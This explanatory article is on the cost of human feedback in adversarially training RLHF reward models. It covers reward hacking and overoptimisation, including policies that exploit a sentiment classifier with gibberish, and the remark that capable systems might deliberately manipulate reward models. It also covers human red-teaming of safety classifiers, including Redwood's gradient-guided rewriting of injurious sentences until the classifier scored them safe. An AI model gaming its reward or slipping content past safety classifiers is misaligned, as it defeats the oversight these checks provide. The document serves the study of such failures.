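# The cost of human feedback in adversarial training of reward models

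## What adversarial training of a reward model involves, and why its cost was questioned

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how people would judge an output, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. Developers train it on a limited number of human judgements, then use its scores in place of human judgement to train a second model, the policy, which produces the outputs. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), saves a great deal of human work. For example, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a policy for two million episodes, each consisting of a prompt, a response and a score, using a reward model built from as few as 5,000 human comparisons.

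The reward model makes mistakes, and training pushes the policy towards them, because a response that the reward model overrates is rewarded as much as one that deserves its score. In adversarial training, which is one remedy, developers search for outputs that the reward model scores highly but people would judge poor, ask people to confirm the errors, and retrain the reward model with the corrected examples included. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) suggested this remedy in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, and in the same passage warned that it might push the need for data "beyond affordable limits". Whether it does depends on how much human work each step takes.

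### From comparisons to a reward model

The usual item of feedback is a comparison: an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Ziegler and colleagues had first tried asking for absolute scores, and found that people could not give them consistently. To turn choices into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of preference that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in full. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B at

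P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Developers take a language model, fit it with a final layer that outputs a single number, and adjust its parameters to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the comparisons they hold:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model scores one response 1.2 and another 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first is σ(0.8), or about 0.69. If the annotator does prefer it, the loss is 0.37; if she prefers the other, it is 1.17. In an adversarial example, the reward model might score a bad response 3 points above a good one. It then gives the correct judgement a probability of only 0.05, and the loss is 3.05. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference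 is proportional in size to the probability the model assigned to the wrong answer. The gradient for this comparison is therefore about twenty times as large as for one the model already gets right by the same margin, which is why labelling failures is more attractive than labelling ordinary outputs.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. A response unlike any that an annotator has seen gets its score purely by extrapolation.

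Annotators can produce many comparisons at once by ranking several responses. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses at a time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ranking four responses yields 6 comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, although comparisons from the same ranking contain much of the same information.

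### Training the policy, and how it finds the errors

In the next stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The standard method subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the model the policy started as. Ziegler and colleagues used the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x, ρ(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β is a number that sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved, in units called nats. One purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy in the region where the reward model's scores still mean something.

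The penalty slows the exploitation of errors but does not remove the incentive. For a given reward r, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales, so an error in r has an exponential effect. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their scores to a standard deviation of 1 and set β to 0.1 on one summarisation task. With those settings, overrating a response by half a standard deviation would multiply its odds against a correctly scored rival by e^5, or about 148. At the β of 0.03 they chose for another task, the factor would be about 17 million. Real training runs move towards this optimum but stop short of it.

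The same group also trained a policy without the penalty. The policy had to continue passages from books, and its reward came from a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews, which stood in for a human judge. It ended up continuing quite different passages with the same string, which began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily". The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for varied output only made the gibberish more varied. The classifier had been trained on real reviews, which contained nothing like this text. Reward models trained on human preferences fail in the same way. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model of this kind earned ever higher predicted reward while its game score collapsed.

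Adversarial training will not repair errors that come from the annotators. Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarisation policy that mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on one dataset, probably because some of them checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The reward model had correctly learned its annotators' habits, so the same people would have approved those summaries if the researchers had sent them back for review.

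There is also a theoretical reason not to expect a reward model free of exploitable errors. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls an imperfect reward unhackable if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that, when every possible stochastic policy is allowed, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant, which would make it useless for training. The aim therefore has to be more limited, such as a reward model that resists exploitation by policies within a certain KL budget, the distance that a policy may move from its starting point.

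### The adversarial training loop

The procedure runs in rounds.

1. The developers set a robustness target: a stated limit on how often, or under how much optimisation, the reward model may fail.
2. People, or an automated attacker, search for candidates: responses that the reward model scores highly and that may well be poor.
3. Annotators review the candidates. The ones they judge to be real errors are confirmed failures, and the share of candidates that turn out this way is the hit rate.
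4. The developers pair each confirmed failure with a better response to the same prompt, add the pair to the comparison data and retrain the reward model.
5. They check the new reward model against the target and, if it falls short, go back to the search.

Ordinary RLHF can also be repeated in rounds. The InstructGPT paper notes that one can keep collecting comparisons on the current best policy and retrain on them. But annotators then label whatever the policy happens to write, and the reward model may already score most of that correctly. Adversarial training puts effort into searching for outputs the reward model scores incorrectly, so that annotators label those instead.

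Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, ran such a loop with an automated attacker. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded. They skipped the human review in step 3 because nearly all the responses the attacker found were real failures, and entered the adversarial response as the worse of each pair. One way to do the check in step 5 is to train policies against the old and new reward models and track how reward and KL divergence change, as in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026).

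### Where the worry about cost came from

The idea predates the language models to which researchers now apply it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observed that a learning system has an adversarial relationship with its reward function, in which the system may be a powerful agent while the reward function is static and cannot respond. They proposed making the reward function an agent too, so that it could look for scenarios that the learning system rated as high in reward but a human would label as low. They said the checking agent must be more powerful than the agent it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense", but did not say how many scenarios the human would have to label. Elsewhere in the paper, they treat human attention as scarce, since nobody has time to inspect every training example in detail. Bukharin and colleagues later pointed out that the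 2016 paper never implemented the scheme, and that relying on human annotators in this way would be "expensive and difficult".

Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, discussed the idea two years later in a short section on adversarial training. They started from image recognition, where the technique had worked best. Researchers alter a picture so slightly that a person would not notice, then train the classifier to give the same answer as before. These examples need no new human labels, because a cat with a few changed pixels is still a cat. Leike and colleagues doubted that anyone could rigorously define this kind of perturbation for the general case. The gibberish story continuations illustrate the difficulty, because they are not slightly altered versions of good continuations, so there is no earlier label to reuse and a person has to look at them. Leike and colleagues therefore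 proposed training agents to search for weaknesses in the reward model, much as a red team searches for holes in an organisation's security, and having the user review what the agents find. They warned that this might be expensive, but did not support the warning with a calculation.

They argue that with unlimited data from the right distribution and a large enough model, one could learn the correct reward function, in the extreme case by storing every answer in a lookup table. The practical question is whether the reward model can become accurate enough from the data that people can label within a realistic budget, which depends on how well it generalises. In the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, continuations were 24 tokens (word pieces) long, from a vocabulary of 50,257, so a single passage had more than 10^112 possible continuations. Yet 5,000 comparisons were enough for good results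 on that task. On ordinary text, then, the reward model generalises from each label to an enormous number of responses that nobody has read.

How many labels are needed is especially uncertain for adversarial examples, because each one is a case where the model has failed to generalise. If correcting one error also corrects similar errors, so that labelling one piece of gibberish teaches the model to give gibberish in general a low score, a modest number of labels will be enough. Otherwise, developers must correct the errors one by one, as if filling in a lookup table. Leike and colleagues thought that systems that have already learned concepts close to human intentions might need far less feedback. But the existence of adversarial examples suggested to them that even a large number of labels might not be enough without the right inductive bias, meaning the built-in tendencies that determine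 how a model generalises.

They also held that an aligned agent should cost no more to train, and perform no worse, than agents trained in other ways, since otherwise developers would have a reason to build unaligned ones. This standard sets no fixed limit on what is affordable, so whether a sum is too high depends on the alternatives.

The paper's only dollar estimate is for a different proposal, annotating existing films as a source of information about human intentions. The Internet Movie Database lists about 500,000 hours of films longer than 40 minutes. At ten hours of work per hour of film and $10 per hour of work, annotating them all would cost about $50 million. By comparison, Lambert puts a smaller present-day contract for preference data at around $500,000. The number of films is finite and annotating them is a one-time expense, but nobody knows in advance how many failures a reward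 model has.

### What the human cost consists of

The cost can grow in three ways, and arguments about affordability go wrong when they run them together.

Each successful round of adversarial training may make the next more expensive, because the remaining failures take more work to find. A poor reward model fails often, so almost any search finds a failure. As the model improves, failures become rarer, so people must search for longer, and more of the candidates sent for review turn out not to be failures.

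Each failure may also need more labels, because annotators disagree even on ordinary material. Those who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four responses, pairs of annotators agreed 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, compared with 25% by chance. A single label is weak evidence at these rates. Responses found in adversarial training may be even harder to judge than average, because a search for responses that fool the reward model can also find ones that fool people.

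Finally, there may be more failures to cover. How well the reward model generalises from each correction affects how many distinct corrections it needs to meet its target, and over how many rounds.

A simple identity keeps these apart:

human cost = sum over all rounds of (search hours × wage + candidates reviewed × labels per candidate × price per label) + cost of the labels spent on checking

candidates reviewed = confirmed failures wanted / hit rate

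The factors in the review term multiply, so if the hit rate halves while the labels per candidate and the number of failures wanted both double, the review work rises eightfold. The hit rate has the widest range of the three. A developer who wants 1,000 confirmed failures, with three labels for each candidate, needs 1,250 candidates and 3,750 labels at a hit rate of 80%, but 100,000 candidates and 300,000 labels at 1%. An automated attacker replaces nearly all the search hours with computing, which the identity leaves out because it covers only human work.

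The price per label has to include the cost of finding good annotators. Ziegler and colleagues report that this meant paying for quality-control questions that never entered the training data and discarding the work of people who did badly. The expense added modestly to the total for a long training run, but they write that in a short one it could easily exceed the cost of the labels themselves, unless the developers spread it over several tasks by keeping the reliable annotators. A round of adversarial training that adds only 1,000 pairs is a short run in this sense.

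## Choosing a robustness target and estimating the comparisons it needs

The number of comparisons a developer needs depends on how robust the reward model must be. The least demanding target is accuracy on ordinary outputs. Given two responses from the starting policy, the reward model should usually score the one people prefer higher. A stricter target is reliability up to a KL budget. The true quality of a policy's responses should keep rising as it trains against the reward model and moves up to, say, 10 nats from its starting point. The strictest target is correctness on every input, which means the reward model doesn't badly overrate any response, however strange.

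These targets differ in how much weight they give to rare responses. The accuracy target weights each response by how often the starting policy writes it. A KL budget of K nats lets a policy concentrate entirely on a group of responses that had a total probability of e^(−K) under the starting policy. That is about 1 response in 400 at 6 nats and about 1 in 22,000 at 10 nats, so annotators who label random outputs will hardly ever see the responses that determine whether the reward model is robust. If the target is correctness on every input, a response's probability doesn't matter.

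### Why accuracy on ordinary outputs is not enough

An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a reward model can pass an accuracy test and fail under optimisation. A policy gives three possible answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model partly responds to an irrelevant feature and scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, ranking the worst answer highest. It errs only on pairs that include the third answer, so it would correctly rank about 92% of pairs of different answers sampled from the policy.

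Light optimisation against this reward model helps. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.05, the optimal policy raises average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.86, at a KL divergence of about 0.5 nats. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches always giving the third answer, average acceptability falls to 0.40, and the divergence rises to 3.9 nats. A comparison involving the third answer would have exposed the error, but only about 4% of random pairs contain one.

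The same thing can happen without any single bad answer. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) deals with best-of-n sampling, a simple way of optimising against a reward model in which the policy writes n responses and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose that the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong answers one with mean μw and standard deviation σw. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, a larger n helps at first and later hurts, because the best of many wrong answers eventually outscores the best of the correct ones. This happens at roughly

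n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ).

With a difference in means of 1 and a σc of 1, the turning point comes at about 260 samples if σw is 1.3 and at about 270,000 if σw is 1.2. Yet the share of pairs (one correct answer, one wrong) that the reward model ranks correctly rises only from 72.9% to 73.9%. The formula is only a leading-order approximation, but it suggests that a developer who tracks accuracy on held-out pairs could easily miss a very large change in robustness.

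Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived a more general version of this result in *Chasing the Tail*. They assumed that the reward model's score depends only on true quality, though it may put responses in the wrong order, and calculated the quality of the optimal policy for any such misordering. For example, a reward model that reverses the order within the best tenth of responses but ranks everything else correctly gets 99% of random pairs right. One that instead reverses the order within the other nine tenths gets only 19% right. According to their formula, at 2 nats the accurate model still yields the better policy, whose average response is at the 92nd percentile of quality, compared with the 84th for the inaccurate model. By 2.9 nats, the inaccurate model yields the better policy, with an average at the 97th percentile compared with the 92nd.

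A developer with a KL budget in mind therefore wants comparisons between responses that already score highly, which the starting policy seldom produces. Responses from a stronger model are easier to get, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the reward model may then learn superficial features that mark where a response came from. Their solution replaces comparisons with rubrics, lists of grading criteria that a language model writes from a pair of responses. Policies trained with rubrics refined on one pair of very good responses per prompt had a win rate of 36.8% on general prompts and 42.2% on finance prompts. When the pair was merely good, the rates were 33.5% and 39.1%. The number of pairs was the same, so the gain came from choosing better ones. The gain was modest, and GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results.

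Collecting more ordinary comparisons may not solve the problem either. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) studied rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, with the weights estimated from n comparisons in the standard way. They measured the estimation error by giving more weight to features in which the compared responses differ more, and found that this error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. But they constructed cases in which a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response stays at least 0.1 below the best achievable reward, on average, for every n above 1. The scores of rarely compared responses remain uncertain, and such a policy tends to pick those whose scores happen to be too high.

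Zhu and colleagues proved that a pessimistic estimate, which lowers the scores of responses on which there is little data, avoids this failure if the data cover the responses a good policy would choose. Pessimism needs no extra labels, but it means passing over good responses that nobody has compared. Adversarial training instead involves paying annotators to find out which high-scoring responses are actually good.

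### Measuring where quality peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of how much optimisation a reward model can withstand. Fitting the curves required many measurements of small differences, which would have cost too much with human labels, so they replaced the annotators with a gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred, and the researchers held back 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each, and tracked the policy's scores under the gold reward model.

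The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted one curve for each method of optimisation:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement in gold score over the starting policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They note that the reinforcement learning curve probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

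Overoptimisation begins where the slope reaches zero. With best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the improvement is α²/(4β). Halving β while α stays the same doubles both the height of the peak and the d at which it occurs, so the usable KL budget quadruples. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at log d = α/β − 1, and its location is even more sensitive to the coefficients. Raising α/β from 3 to 4 would move it from about 55 nats to about 400.

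Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to responses unlike those in the training data, where the reward model's score tracks true quality less closely. They attribute α to ordinary noise in the scores. If so, adversarial training should work mainly by lowering β, since it supplies comparisons from the region where the reward model is extrapolating. A developer could choose as the target the KL divergence a policy should reach before true quality peaks, then count how many confirmed failures it takes to move the peak there.

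Any such target has to specify the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same result, and they advise against comparing different methods by KL. They also point out that a very small but well-aimed change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially while using little KL. Policy size mattered less, with a 6-billion-parameter policy peaking at almost the same KL as the 1.2-billion-parameter one. This is encouraging for developers who hope to reuse a reward model with a larger policy, although two sizes are little evidence.

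With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data always helped, and larger reward models usually improved faster. But α and β followed a clean law only in the size of the reward model, not in the number of comparisons, so the experiment gives no formula for how many comparisons a given KL budget needs.

It does show that training repeatedly on the same comparisons does not replace collecting new ones. After one pass over 2,000 comparisons, the loss on held-out data was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 gave a loss of 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The threshold of 2,000 applies to reward models that start without any preference data. A round of adversarial training with 1,000 pairs may still be large enough, because those pairs correct a reward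 model that already works.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or amount of training data. This seems to contradict the examples in which accuracy barely predicts robustness. The likely explanation is that all the reward models in the study learned from the same kind of data, so errors on common and rare responses shrank together. Adversarial training changes the mix of data, so a held-out set of ordinary pairs may miss most of its benefit.

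The experiment's results are probably too optimistic for two reasons. Labels from a gold reward model are perfectly consistent, unlike human labels, and the policies were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues expect that more capable systems might do so, in which case the fitted curves could stop holding.

### How many comparisons a KL budget needs

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the missing formula, first in a simplified mathematical model and then in an experiment. In the model there is a large stock of possible responses. The true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p, so p indicates how far comparisons made for one prompt are of use for another.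 The developer has M comparisons. The policy sees their results, may move K nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about rewards, and picks one suitable response. Its gain is the expected reward of that response minus μ, and Aouad and colleagues proved that

gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ).

The gain thus has two separate ceilings, one from the KL budget and one from the data, and the lower one applies.

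The proof treats the limit on the policy and the limit on the data separately. The starting policy earns μ on average, and its chance of producing a response far above that average falls off as in a normal distribution. A policy within K nats of it can produce such responses more often, but a standard inequality caps the average gain at K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The cap is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). For the data, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The results carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than the best compared response that suits the prompt. There are at most about 2pM such responses, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is, on average, no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

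To show that a policy can come close to these ceilings, Aouad and colleagues also gave a procedure. The developer selects √(2M) responses and has annotators compare every possible pair of them, which produces a complete ranking. The policy draws about e^K of the suitable responses in the ranking at random, or all of them if there are fewer, and takes the best. For large budgets its gain approaches

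σ √( 2 · min( K, log(p√(2M)) ) ).

This differs from the ceiling because 1,000 comparisons are only enough to fully rank 44 responses. The results also hold for noisy labels if the noise follows the Bradley-Terry model, but the procedure then needs more data before the gain approaches this value.

The ceiling depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so extra data raises it slowly. With p = 1, the most favourable case, the ceiling is about 3.9σ for 1,000 comparisons and only about 5.4σ for 1,000,000. The higher figure assumes a KL budget of at least 14.5 nats. At 10 nats, the gain cannot exceed 4.5σ, however much data is collected.

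The formula can also be solved for the number of comparisons at which the data stop being the tighter limit. The table gives this number for p = 1, first under the ceiling, which no choice of pairs made in advance can exceed, and then for the full-ranking procedure.

| KL budget | Ceiling on the gain | Comparisons needed at the very least | Comparisons needed with a full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
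| 6 nats | 3.5σ | about 200 | about 81,000 |
| 8 nats | 4.0σ | about 1,500 | about 4.4 million |
| 10 nats | 4.5σ | about 11,000 | about 243 million |

Going from 6 to 10 nats therefore adds one standard deviation of reward but takes at least e^4 (about 55) times as many comparisons, and e^8 (about 3,000) times as many with the full ranking. If p is 0.01 instead of 1, the minimum rises a hundredfold and the full-ranking figure ten-thousandfold. The two columns are too far apart for the theory to predict how many comparisons a real project needs, but in both, the number grows exponentially with the KL budget.

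Aouad and colleagues tested the shape of the law with a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the training signal for reward models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, a fixed policy wrote 600 responses, which the researchers paired into 300 comparisons. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, increasing the number of prompts and keeping 300 comparisons for each. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded the highest gold score reached with each reward model.

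For the smallest reward models, with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, one in √M 80.3% and a straight line in M 57.1%. The two logarithmic curves look nearly alike over this range, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noise-free ones, log M fitted slightly better. For the two larger sizes, with noise-free labels, the tests favoured √(log M). Results were similar when the researchers used an idealised version of reinforcement learning, reweighting existing responses instead of training a policy.

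The experiment therefore rules out growth in proportion to M or √M much more firmly than it identifies the exact law. Extrapolations still depend on that law, since going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons doubles the gain if it grows with log M but adds only about 41% if it grows with √(log M). Because a and b are free parameters, the fit also does not confirm the absolute numbers in the table. No human supplied any labels. The curve fitted well even though the gold scores were not normally distributed for the four prompts examined closely.

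The theorem's most important limit for adversarial training is its assumption that the developer chooses pairs without using any information about the rewards. Adversarial training violates this assumption because it deliberately looks for overrated responses. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of adaptive collection to future work.

A simple argument gives a rough estimate of how much it might help within their model. If labels have no noise, annotators can run a knockout tournament, in which the winner of each comparison meets another winner. A tournament finds the best of M + 1 responses with M comparisons, whereas the full ranking covers only √(2M) responses. For p = 1 and 10 nats, a tournament would cut the requirement from 243 million comparisons to about 22,000. It would not raise the ceiling, because in this model nobody learns anything about a response until it appears in a comparison.

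Real reward models differ in that respect because they generalise to responses that nobody has compared. The reward models in the experiment, for instance, were given prompts absent from their training data. If corrections generalise in the same way, a well-chosen comparison could be far more useful than the formula implies. The extent of this generalisation is disputed, with estimates of the number of corrections ranging from linear to exponential growth.

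The law is most useful for estimating how many ordinary comparisons a developer would need to reach the target without adversarial training. Suppose that 50,000 comparisons support a budget of 6 nats and the developer wants 10. Even at the lower rate of growth, this would take about 2.7 million comparisons. The 1,000 confirmed failures in the earlier example take 300,000 labels even at a hit rate of 1%. Adversarial training could therefore need fewer labels even when most candidates are false alarms, as long as a few thousand confirmed failures are enough to move the peak from 6 to 10 nats. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues tested this.

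### Correctness on every input

When the target is correctness on every input, most of the theory comes from image recognition, where the goal is a classifier that withstands any sufficiently small change to a picture. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that this can require far more data than ordinary accuracy. In their main example, a classifier must separate two classes using D numerical features. Each feature's average differs between the classes by much less than the feature's noise, which has a standard deviation of the order of D^(1/4). A single labelled example is still enough for an error rate of 1%, because the classifier can combine weak evidence from many features.

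An attacker who may shift every feature by a small amount ε can mislead the classifier by pushing all the features slightly in the wrong direction at once. To keep the error at 1% under such attacks, the classifier needs on the order of ε²√D examples, where D is the number of features, unless ε is tiny. With fewer than about ε²√D / log D examples, every possible learning algorithm has an error close to 50%, so better training methods cannot remove the requirement. A problem with 100 times as many features needs about ten times as many examples.

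The result depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second example, every feature is either +1 or −1. Rounding each feature to the nearer of the two values undoes any attack with ε below 1, and a single labelled example is again enough. A linear classifier without the rounding step still needs many examples. This illustrates Leike and colleagues' point about inductive bias, that the right built-in assumption makes the additional data unnecessary.

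Schmidt and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it resisted almost all attacks on its training pictures. It classified 87% of new pictures correctly, but only 47% once an attacker had altered them. On photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training examples than accuracy under attack did.

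Two groups soon replied that the additional examples do not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled data, used it to label a large set of new examples, and then ran adversarial training on everything. They proved that in Schmidt and colleagues' main example this method achieves robustness with no more labels than ordinary accuracy requires. Their guarantee requires 72 times as many examples as the guarantee for fully labelled data, but that factor stays constant as the problem grows. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, proved a similar result in which one labelled example is enough.

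The experiments agreed with the theory. Uesato and colleagues started with 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, from which the best existing method learned to classify 32.5% of attacked pictures correctly. Adding 32,000 unlabelled pictures raised this to 54.1%, and with labels, the same pictures would have raised it to 55.5%. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled pictures to the full labelled set and reached 62.5% against the strongest attack they tried, compared with 55.4% for a leading method without the extra pictures. On the house numbers, replacing machine-made labels on 531,000 pictures with the true ones improved accuracy under attack by at most one percentage point.

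Uesato and colleagues attribute failure under attack to two sources. The classifier may be wrong about the original picture, or it may change its answer when the picture changes slightly. Only the first requires labels to correct. The second accounted for most of the failures, and developers can train the classifier to be consistent using any picture, labeled or not.

Some of this carries over to reward models. Changing the layout or adding a polite opening sentence should rarely turn a bad response into a good one, so developers can train a reward model to score both versions alike without asking anyone which is better. An automated attacker could generate any number of such pairs, and people would only need to check that the edits don't change the quality of the response.

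The failures that matter most in policy training, such as the gibberish story continuations, have no correctly judged original to match. Carmon and colleagues' method works because the first classifier labels most of the new examples correctly, but a reward model by definition labels its own adversarial examples wrongly. Training it on those labels would reinforce the error, so a person or a trusted substitute has to supply the right judgement.

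Direct evidence on text is also scarce. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 77 papers on how training data affect robustness and concluded that training a robust model takes more examples than training one that is only accurate, especially when the data have many features. But most of the papers ran their experiments only on images and based their proofs on simple artificial distributions, and the survey cautions that the findings may not apply elsewhere.

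The theorems on images also rely on a limit, ε, on what the attacker may change. Leike and colleagues doubted that anyone could define such a limit for the general case, and without one there is no formula for how many comparisons a developer needs to make a reward model correct on every input. In practice developers have to narrow the target, either to a KL budget or to a stated failure rate against a particular kind of attack, which they can check with a finite number of labels.

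## Finding failures with human attackers

The most direct way to find a model's failures is to pay people to fool it. Between 2019 and 2022, several research groups did this with classifiers (models that sort text into categories) and recorded how much human work it took. The models were small, so the absolute figures are now out of date, but how the figures changed as the models improved is still relevant.

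Of these projects, one at Redwood Research, an AI alignment organisation, came closest to training a reward model. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, had earlier led the 2019 work on fine-tuning from human preferences. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise sentences that describe an injury. A language model suggested one-sentence continuations of fan-fiction stories, and the classifier screened them until it scored one as safe. The classifier did much the same job as a reward model, but it scored a single property and learned from yes-or-no labels instead of comparisons. A failure was a sentence that described an injury but that the classifier scored as safe.

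### Instructions, feedback and pay

Attackers need a definition of failure that they can apply to odd cases. At Redwood, a sentence counted as injurious if it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier one was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to be at least as bad as a cut or a bruise, and a longer document covered borderline cases. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) used a looser definition, in which attackers wrote offensive messages, meaning anything unacceptable in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied some of Redwood's contractors, found that people with a background in creative writing, some understanding of machine learning and plenty of patience did best.

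Attackers also see how the model reacts. Redwood's contractors typed a story into a web page that displayed the classifier's estimated probability of injury, and they could submit the text once that fell below 5%. They could therefore tell whether a change was helping before the text reached the threshold. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave writers similar feedback in *Adversarial NLI*, which covers natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Each writer received a passage and a target answer, such as "contradiction", and tried to write a statement for which that answer was right but the model chose another. The writer saw the probability the model gave to each answer and had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds.

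Nie and colleagues paid writers a standard rate, plus a bonus for every statement that fooled the model and that other people confirmed. They raised the pay as the rounds became harder. Two people checked each apparent success, and a third settled disagreements, because a writer who misjudges the right answer will also appear to have fooled the model. Dinan and colleagues awarded points with no cash value and allowed two tries for each point. The Redwood paper does not report hourly pay because a third party handled the labelling and the researchers had no access to the figures.

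### Three attacks on the injury classifier

Redwood ran three rounds of adversarial training, each with a different attack. In the first, contractors wrote stories from scratch. In the second, the researchers had the language model GPT-3 paraphrase the stories from the first round, discarded the paraphrases that the classifier already caught, and sent the rest to labellers. In the third, contractors rewrote injurious stories using a tool that highlighted the words the classifier's score was most sensitive to, as measured by the gradient. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, ordered by how much each would lower the score. The contractor then looked for replacements that left the injury in place.

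In one recorded session, the attacker started with a sentence in which a character expected to search over a hundred bodies in a building. The classifier's estimated probability of injury was 67%. It fell to 27% after eight minutes of edits, such as replacing "binoculars" with "rifle" earlier in the story, and to 0.34% after 21 minutes. Twice, the score rose again when the attacker added a clause by hand, once from 0.59% to 7.2%. By the end, the character was "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies", and a reader could reasonably doubt that the sentence still described an injury.

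| Attack | Snippets added to the training data | Share that labellers judged injurious | Confirmed failures, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 1,492 | 46% | 690 |
| GPT-3 paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% | 2,630 |
| Rewriting with the tool | 4,904 | 62% | 3,040 |

A snippet is a three-sentence story opening and its continuation. Every snippet in the table had already got past the classifier, so the share judged injurious is the hit rate. This rate was well below 100% even for stories that contractors wrote to be injurious. Labellers could answer "unsure", which training treated as injurious, so the share useful for training may have been somewhat higher.

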